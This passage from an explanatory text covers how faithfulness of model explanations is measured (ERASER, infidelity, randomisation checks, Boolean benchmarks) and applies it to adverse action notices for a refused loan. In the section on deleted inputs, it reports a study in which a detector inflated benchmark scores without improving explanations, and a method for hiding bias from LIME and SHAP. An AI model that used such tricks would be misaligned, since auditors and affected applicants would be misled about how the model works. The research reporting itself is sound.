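Most published tests follow this pattern with the choices already made. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets, defined two of the best-known measures. If R is the set of features that an explanation names, x is the input and s is the model's probability for its original answer, then

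comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

A high comprehensiveness score counts in an explanation's favour because the model becomes much less confident without the named features. A low sufficiency score also counts in its favour, because the model is almost as confident with those features alone as with the full input.

We can calculate both for the loan model by using the score in points instead of a probability and setting removed marks to 0.

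| Marks named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history and late payment, {h, d} | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Late payment and inquiries, {d, q} | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

{h, d} is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but {d, q} is better by sufficiency. The rankings differ because of the joint penalty. Removing the short history from the full record takes away all 4 points, but keeping the short history without the high card use restores none of them.

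The disagreement disappears if we test the decision instead of the score. Removing either pair leads to an approval, and neither pair alone is enough for a refusal.

In this model, naming an extra mark never lowers an explanation's comprehensiveness, and naming the whole file gives the maximum of 9.5. It is therefore only fair to compare explanations of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues score the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in each ranking and average the results. They also report scores for words chosen at random, since a value such as 0.13 means little by itself.

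On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random words. Attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as important, but deleting the words it picked affected the model's output less. DeYoung and colleagues presented the measures as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

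### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the set of features named, so they ignore the sizes of the numbers in a feature attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses them. If φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a change subtracted from the input, then

infidelity = average over I of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

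φ · I is how far the attribution predicts the output will fall, and the rest of the expression is how far it actually falls. Lower infidelity is better, and an attribution that predicts every change perfectly scores 0.

For the loan model, φ · I is the sum of the scores of the removed marks. The Shapley values for h, u, d and q are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, while the effects of removing each mark alone are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5.

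| Marks removed at a time | Infidelity of the Shapley values | Infidelity of the single-removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0 |
| Two | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| All four | 0 | 16 |

The single-removal effects win, tie or lose depending on how many marks the tester removes. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the best explanation depends on the changes being tested. Single-removal effects are best for single-feature removals, the gradient is best for very small changes to one feature, and Shapley values are best for a particular random choice of subsets. They regard this as a way to unify the methods. It also means that testers can determine which explanation wins by choosing the changes, so they should choose changes whose effects the reader will want to predict. For example, an applicant who can correct one entry on the file should be given the single-removal effects.

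Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity is pleasant for users, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gives the same explanation for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity.

### Why the measures disagree

The loan example isn't a freak case. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features and three attributions for the same output.

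| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the reversals in ranking don't depend on the model behaving strangely in that way.

To locate the source of such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write every measure in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

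faithfulness of e = A over ω drawn from ν of [ℓ(ω)]

Here e is the explanation, ν determines which comparisons ω to make, ℓ assesses the model's response to each one, and A combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published measures this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of the eight are enough to show how the parts vary.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
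|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | How far the score falls | One comparison only |
| Sufficiency | The named features alone | How little the score falls | One comparison only |
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | Squared error of the predicted fall | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | The actual fall, paired with the sum of the attribution scores | Correlation |

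Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the differences. Researchers might disagree about what faithfulness is, or they might agree on what to measure but use instruments that differ in accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third reason, which is that everyone agrees an explanation must be correct about the model, but the word "faithful" doesn't specify what the explanation claims. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed completing it with the causes that people read into an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues would complete it according to how the explanation is used.

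This account fits the loan example well because comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different claims about the named marks. Both results are correct, so better measurement would not make them agree.

Shanklin and colleagues have weaker evidence that researchers share one standard of accuracy, because they include a measure in their scheme only if it is based on the model's scores. They limit their conclusion to such measures. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the internal computation would reject all eight measures, because they would disagree about what faithfulness is.

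### Inputs with parts deleted

Some critics think the measures themselves are defective, mainly because deleting words or pixels creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. If a classifier becomes less confident about a film review after someone deletes a tenth of its words, those words may have mattered, or the classifier may be reacting to broken sentences. The loan model avoids the problem because every combination of marks is a record the bank could receive.

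Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how badly a model that recognises altered text can distort the scores. They trained a detector to distinguish whole reviews, the highlighted words alone, and reviews without the highlighted words, and put it in front of a film-review classifier. Whole reviews went to the original classifier. The program reported complete confidence in the original answer for the highlighted words alone, and no confidence in it for reviews without them.

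The predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness score of the attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly highlighted words, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved with the unmodified classifier. Slack and colleagues used a similar trick to hide bias from LIME and SHAP, but this one improves an explanation's test result without changing the explanation.

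Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Delete the top-ranked features from all the training data, train a new model and see how much accuracy it loses. Hsia and colleagues object that the new model is no longer the one that needed explaining.
- Train the model on randomly masked texts from the start, as Hase, Xie and Bansal suggest in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). This works for an owner who is willing to use that model, but not for an auditor who receives a finished one.
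- Weaken words instead of deleting them. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a version that sets some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero, and more of them if the test is supposed to remove the word and its importance score is high. The altered embeddings are closer to the originals but still unusual.
- Let a separate evaluator, trained on masked texts, judge the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues found that an explanation could get a perfect result by encoding the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for one answer and a comma for the other.

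Replacing the words with plausible alternatives, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did, seems the best option for text. It still requires judgement, because the result depends on what the replacement words mean.

### When a measure is wrong

Shanklin and colleagues quote even harsher verdicts, including one study's conclusion that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Their own account may seem too generous by comparison, as if every measure were partly right.

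But for a given claim, a measure can be plainly the wrong test. Suppose the claim is that three named marks were enough for a refusal. The claim is false for the short history, late payment and inquiries, which score only 5.5 together. It is true for the short history, high card use and inquiries, which score 6.5. Comprehensiveness ranks the false explanation higher, at 9.5 against 6.5, because removing the short history, late payment and inquiries leaves only high card use, which adds nothing alone.

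The same reasoning applies to the film-review experiment. The inflated scores correctly measure how the modified program treats altered reviews, but they are misleading evidence about ordinary reviews, which are what readers of a benchmark want to know about. Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can raise the comprehensiveness score without improving the explanation, which is a good reason not to publish rankings based on it. Because they had to modify the program to get this result, they didn't show that comprehensiveness misranks explanations of an unmodified classifier.

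The two views are therefore compatible. The word "faithful" does not specify which claim an explanation must satisfy, and many measures are unfit for the claims that people use them to test. The more tolerant view risks letting a company choose whichever claim its explanation happens to satisfy. Shanklin and colleagues answer that the choice must be justified by the setting, and they try to justify one for American refusal notices, which the next section discusses.

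### Randomising the model's weights

The measures above all depend on altered inputs, so tests that don't are useful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input, and checked whether the saliency map changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

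A method that describes what a network has learned should give a different map when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several layers were randomized, so someone looking at the map might not have noticed any difference.

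Later work weakened these conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their maps should then look alike. They designed tasks where the correct map for a trained network would differ from a random network's. In one, each image showed an object from one group, such as an espresso, beside an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, correctly highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and highlighting both objects for the random one.

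*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems with the randomisation test. First, the test uses an image similarity score to compare maps from before and after randomisation, and maps of pure noise get the best possible result because no two of them match. This favours gradients, which tend to look noisy. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after. The test counts that similarity against the map. In the paper's experiments, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test but much better on a test that covered parts of the image.

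Binder and colleagues conclude that the test shouldn't be used to rank methods, and this seems right. If the map stays the same when the loan model's weights change, that is a warning that needs investigating. Passing the test is only weak evidence for the method, since even one that always swapped the scores for the late payment and the inquiries would give new numbers whenever the weights changed. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the test necessary but not sufficient.

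Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy can still reveal things that deletion tests miss. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the stop with the highest attribution changed one trained network's next choice 47% of the time, but it also changed an untrained copy's choice 27% of the time. Part of the effect therefore came from the network's design and not from anything it had learned, which makes the 47% weaker evidence for the attribution. The deletion test also barely helped in choosing among three attribution methods, whose success rates differed by at most 0.02.

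### Models with a known explanation

Another approach is to build a model whose correct explanation is known in advance. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, used random logical formulae with 3 to 10 true-or-false variables. For methods that need gradients, they trained networks to reproduce each formula without error. They calculated each variable's degree of responsibility exactly and used it as the correct answer.

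They then measured how far each method's scores were from the correct ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two ways of dividing a total and is 0 when they match. The table shows the averages for formulae with 10 variables. "Monotonic" formulae use only "and" and "or", so making a variable true can never make the formula false. The others also use "not" and "exactly one of".

| Method | Monotonic | Non-monotonic |
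|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Plain gradient | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX, a version of ReX for this kind of data, was the most accurate. It is also the researchers' own tool, and it estimates the quantity they chose as the correct answer. Shapley values measure a different quantity. For the refused loan, the responsibilities of the four marks, scaled to add up to 1, are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, while the Shapley values for the decision are 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12. Both sets of values are exact, but the Shapley values would be scored as partly wrong on this benchmark.

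Tritscher and colleagues, whose earlier benchmark inspired this one, defined the correct answer differently. In "true or true", changing either part alone leaves the result true, so they counted neither as relevant. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues count both, just as the late payment and the inquiries share responsibility for the refusal. When they repeated the earlier test on a formula that combines two "exactly one of" conditions, the plain gradient found exactly the relevant variables in 77% of cases and B-ReX in 64%. B-ReX scored higher than the gradient on the three simpler formulae.

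A known-answer benchmark still requires someone to decide what the explanation claims, but once they have decided, the facts are not open to dispute. LIBERTy is a benchmark of this kind for concepts in text, with a computed effect as the known answer.

A formula specifies the output only when every variable is true or false, but a gradient depends on how the network behaves between those values. A gradient can therefore describe the network accurately and still get a poor result. These small formulae are also unlike the tasks of a large model, so a method that succeeds on them needs further testing. Failure on them is still serious evidence against a method that claims to measure responsibility.

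### Testing the measures

Researchers can test a measure of faithfulness much as they test an explanation, by giving it cases where the right verdict is clear. Shanklin and colleagues describe two such studies. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for saliency maps and found that the measures did not all measure the same thing. In 2022, Chan and colleagues counted how often each measure they tested rated a faithful explanation above a random one.

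Faithfulness measures for a language model's written reasoning also need to be tested. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, develops a framework for checking how reliable these measures are and argues that no single measure is enough for all tasks.

Beating random explanations is a low standard, but a measure that fails it is useless. A reliable measure may still test the wrong claim, as comprehensiveness did for the three marks that were supposedly enough for a refusal. It makes sense to identify the kind of explanation first, then look for a result that would prove the explanation false.

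| Explanation | What it claims | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual input | The model gives the foil for this input | The model gives something else when run on it (for a language model, in a new conversation) |
| Minimal change | No smaller change gives the foil | A wider search or an exact solver finds a smaller one |
| Sufficient set | The output stays the same whatever the other features are | Some change to the other features alters the output |
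| Actual cause | Changing all these features, with stated others fixed, changes the output, and changing only some of them does not | No change to them alters the output, or changing only some of them is enough |
| Shapley values | These are the average contributions relative to a stated reference | An exact calculation with the same reference gives other numbers |
| Attribution used for prediction | The scores predict the effect of the changes the reader has in mind | Infidelity is high for those changes |
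| Surrogate | It imitates the model near this input | The two give different outputs for real inputs nearby |
| Effect of a concept in a text | Changing the concept changes the output by this much | Pairs of texts that differ in the concept show another effect |
| Internal value | The network used this value to produce the output | Patching it has no effect even with backups disabled, or patching works just as well in a layer with random weights |
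| Reasons from a language model | These considerations determine its answers | The reasons don't help an observer predict its answers to similar questions, so the simulatability gain is zero or negative |

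## A worked case: giving reasons for a refused loan

If the bank in the loan example is American, it must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving the completed application. If it refuses the loan, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Lenders call the notice of refusal an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes these duties, and Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the details.

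### What American law requires

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons for a refusal to be specific and to include the "principal reason(s)". Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds a requirement of faithfulness, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bank may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A separate law requires the bank to disclose the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, but the bank can't simply give those factors as its reasons for refusing the loan.

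The bank does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so "length of credit history" is presumably acceptable too. In the version of the loan model with referrals, if a member of staff refuses an applicant the model referred, the reasons must come from both the score and the staff member's assessment.

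### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex algorithms. A lender that failed to give accurate reasons could not defend itself by saying that it didn't understand its own model. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This warning and Rudin's similar objection apply to surrogates, but not to a counterfactual that the bank has checked by running its own model.

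In May 2025, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew this circular, along with a 2023 circular on the same notices and dozens of other documents. It gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and no specific objection to either circular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The guidance was never binding, so the duty to give accurate reasons remains. But the CFPB announced at the same time that it was cutting back its own enforcement, which may matter more to a refused applicant than the loss of the circulars.

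A new rule followed in April 2026 and took effect on July 21. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend this. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress, lists the other provisions that the rule amended, which concern special credit programmes and discouraging people from applying. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notice requirements in place.

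### The position in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too poor. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets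 must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, so refused applicants may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then.

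### The Wells Fargo procedure

Neither American nor European law tells the bank how to calculate its reasons. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for which the company later filed a patent application:

1. Put closely related features into groups that an applicant would recognise, such as "late payments".
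2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the groups by Shapley values, switching each group as a whole.
4. Give the groups with the largest values as the principal reasons.

One of Nair and colleagues' examples, a simulated applicant, shows why related features need to be grouped. The applicant's data included three measures of overdue debt, which separately accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference from the reference. The age of the applicant's credit history accounted for 27%. A two-reason notice would therefore have given two nearly identical reasons, both about overdue debt. When Nair and colleagues grouped the features, overdue debt accounted for 76% and credit history for 30%, with small negative values for other groups. Grouping also avoids running the model on implausible records that combine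 one applicant's value for a feature with another applicant's value for a closely related one.

In the small loan model, each of the four marks can be its own group. With a reference applicant who has no marks, the late payment and the inquiries have the largest Shapley values, as calculated earlier, so a notice giving two reasons would list those.

This notice would not serve the applicant well. Correcting either of these marks alone would not have changed the refusal, but correcting the card use alone would have, and the notice doesn't mention it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the card-use entry were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

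Ranking the marks by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice, but that ranking fails when either of two factors triggers the same penalty on its own. Suppose the model adds a total of 4 points if the applicant has a short history, high card use, or both.

| Mark | Shapley value in both models | Corrected alone, if the penalty needs both factors | Corrected alone, if either factor is enough |
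|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 5.5, approve | 9.5, refuse |
| High card use | 2 | 5.5, approve | 9.5, refuse |
| Late payment | 3 | 6.5, refuse | 6.5, refuse |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 7, refuse | 7, refuse |

In the altered model, correcting the history or the card use alone doesn't change the score, so single corrections attribute none of the 4 points to either factor. Yet correcting both would lower the score to 5.5 and get the applicant the loan. The Shapley values attribute some of the points to each factor, but they are identical in the two models, so the applicant can't learn from them whether lower card use would have been enough.

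Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against ranking reasons by Shapley value but don't supply a replacement rule. The minimal changes described earlier seem a better starting point, since they handle both cases. They are {h}, {u} and {d, q} in the original model, and {h, u} and {d, q} in the altered one. However, a large model may have too many minimal changes to list.

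### Which reference applicant to use

Nair and colleagues allow any approved profile to serve as the reference. They report that lenders commonly use a profile with the best or nearly the best value of every feature, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the approved profile closest to the refused applicant, which would show the smallest change needed. They caution that the position of the cut-off in the data is an estimate, and that a reference that differs for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

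The purposes of the duty help with this choice. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and wanted applicants to be able to improve their credit or correct errors. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which says applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

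Shanklin and colleagues argue that these purposes favour a reference close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, and a nearly perfect applicant scores far higher than approval requires. The official interpretation partly supports this, since one of its two example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The other compares the applicant with everyone who applied, so the law doesn't require a reference close to the cut-off, even though its purposes seem to favour one.

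In the worked example in Nair and colleagues, the model refuses applicants whose probability of default is above 25%. One refused applicant has a probability of 29.4%, and the reference applicant has 1.6%. The procedure divides up the difference between them in log-odds, which is 3.24, but the refused applicant missed the cut-off by only 0.22. About 93% of the 3.24 therefore lies between the cut-off and the reference applicant, and the refused applicant didn't need to make up any of that part. The procedure ranks the age of the credit history first, with 59% of the difference, although fewer inquiries would probably have been enough for an approval.

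Using a reference near the cut-off also changes the reasons in the small loan model. An approved applicant can score at most 5.5, and three records have that score. All three have the late payment and the inquiries. One also has a short history, another has high card use, and the third has neither.

| Reference | Short history | High card use | Late payment | Inquiries | Two reasons named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
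| No marks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Late payment, inquiries |
| The three records that score 5.5, averaged equally | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Short history, high card use |
| Only a short history and high card use | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | Late payment, inquiries |

When the references nearest the cut-off are used, the notice lists the two marks for which correcting either one would have changed the decision. But it would list the same two for the altered model, where the applicant would have to correct both. A better reference can therefore improve the list of reasons without showing how those reasons combine.

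A bank that compares refused applicants with people who narrowly passed still has to choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov tested the effect of this choice on simulated credit records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with those the model treated most similarly to the applicant. This changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%. The choice of reference therefore affected the leading reason much more than the model's errors did.

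The most extreme case is an applicant with a seriously overdue account who was using 53% of the available credit. Applicants in the random sample also used 53% on average, but only about half had any overdue account, so overdue debt was the leading reason in that comparison. The similar applicants all had overdue accounts but used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the leading reason.

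The second reason in the comparison with the random sample was the age of the applicant's credit history, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation so that a short history lowers the risk when credit use is high. A notice that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would have been accurate, but almost any reader would have thought it meant the history was too short. Lenders are allowed to leave out how a factor counted, but this is harmless only when the direction is obvious.

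A bank could also pick whichever reference gives the most convenient reasons, just as it could pick the most convenient method. To prevent this, it should fix the rule for choosing references before it sees the applications, and disclose the rule to its regulator. The rule can still assign different references to different applicants.

### Commercial tools

Other companies sell software that produces reasons for these notices. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess to test several of these products in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Some of the tools reliably identified features that were important in the lending models, but no tool was best for every regulatory task. Shanklin and colleagues note that the tests used several criteria to judge the reasons, so a bank would need to know which criterion a product had done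 well on. A tool that finds the features with the largest effect on the score could still produce the notice that leaves out card use.

### What counterfactual advice assumes

Telling the applicant that they would have got the loan with low card use is more useful, but it can still mislead someone who treats it as advice. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan observe that counterfactuals and lists of principal reasons both highlight a few features and withhold the rest. They argue that the usefulness of both depends on easily overlooked assumptions.

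Explanations that tell a refused applicant which features to change assume that each change corresponds to a clear action. The applicant could lower their card use by paying off debt or by getting a higher credit limit, but asking for a higher limit may add an inquiry to their file. These explanations also assume that the data can show how changes in different features compare. The lender can't tell from the spread of card use among borrowers how hard it would be for this applicant to repay $3,000. Explanations also tend to treat a feature as if it mattered only to the loan, but an applicant who puts all their savings into paying off a card may then be unable to pay the rent.

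Barocas and colleagues also point out that such advice assumes that the model is stable, that it has only two outcomes, and that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts. If the bank lowers its cut-off from 6 to 5 while the applicant is paying off the card, their new score of 5.5 will be too high. Nair and colleagues recommend building models in which, for example, more late payments can never lower the predicted risk. This would satisfy the assumption about direction, but not the other two.

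These problems don't make the counterfactual false, because it describes the decision the bank has already made. The bank should word it as a statement about that decision, not as a promise about the next application.

### Three notices for the applicant

The bank could send the applicant a plain list:

> We refused your application. The principal reasons were the length of your credit history, your use of available credit, a late payment and the number of recent credit inquiries.

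The list implies only that the model scored these four factors and that each counted towards the refusal. Both are true, since each mark belongs to at least one minimal change. The list omits nothing and stays within the suggested limit of four reasons. But a complete list fits that limit only because the model has four inputs, and it doesn't show the applicant which corrections would have mattered.

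The bank could instead tell the applicant what was enough for a refusal:

> Your short credit history, high use of available credit and late payment were together enough for us to refuse your application, however many recent inquiries you had.

According to this statement, the three marks are a sufficient set, and the bank can check that by running two records, which score 9.5 and 7. The statement would help an applicant who was planning to wait for the inquiries to drop off the file and change nothing else. But it would be just as true with the inquiries in place of the late payment, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the inquiries didn't matter. If the inquiries count as a principal reason, the bank can't use this statement as the whole notice.

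A longer notice could explain the refusal by contrast with an approval:

> We refused your application because you had a short credit history, high use of available credit, a late payment and many recent inquiries. We would have approved it if your history had been longer or your use of credit lower, with everything else unchanged. We would also have approved it if you had had neither the late payment nor the many recent inquiries, but removing only one of these would not have been enough. This describes our decision on this application and does not guarantee the outcome of a future one.

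This notice lists all four factors, which way each one counted, and every minimal change. The bank can check its claims about other outcomes by running five changed records: one for each mark corrected alone, and one with the late payment and the inquiries corrected together. An applicant would know from the notice that a mistake in the card-use entry changed the decision but a mistake in the late-payment entry didn't. The notice also gives the kind of information that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. For this applicant, it is the best of the three notices. A bank with a larger model would have to select from the minimal changes, and should tell the applicant that the list is incomplete and how it chose them.
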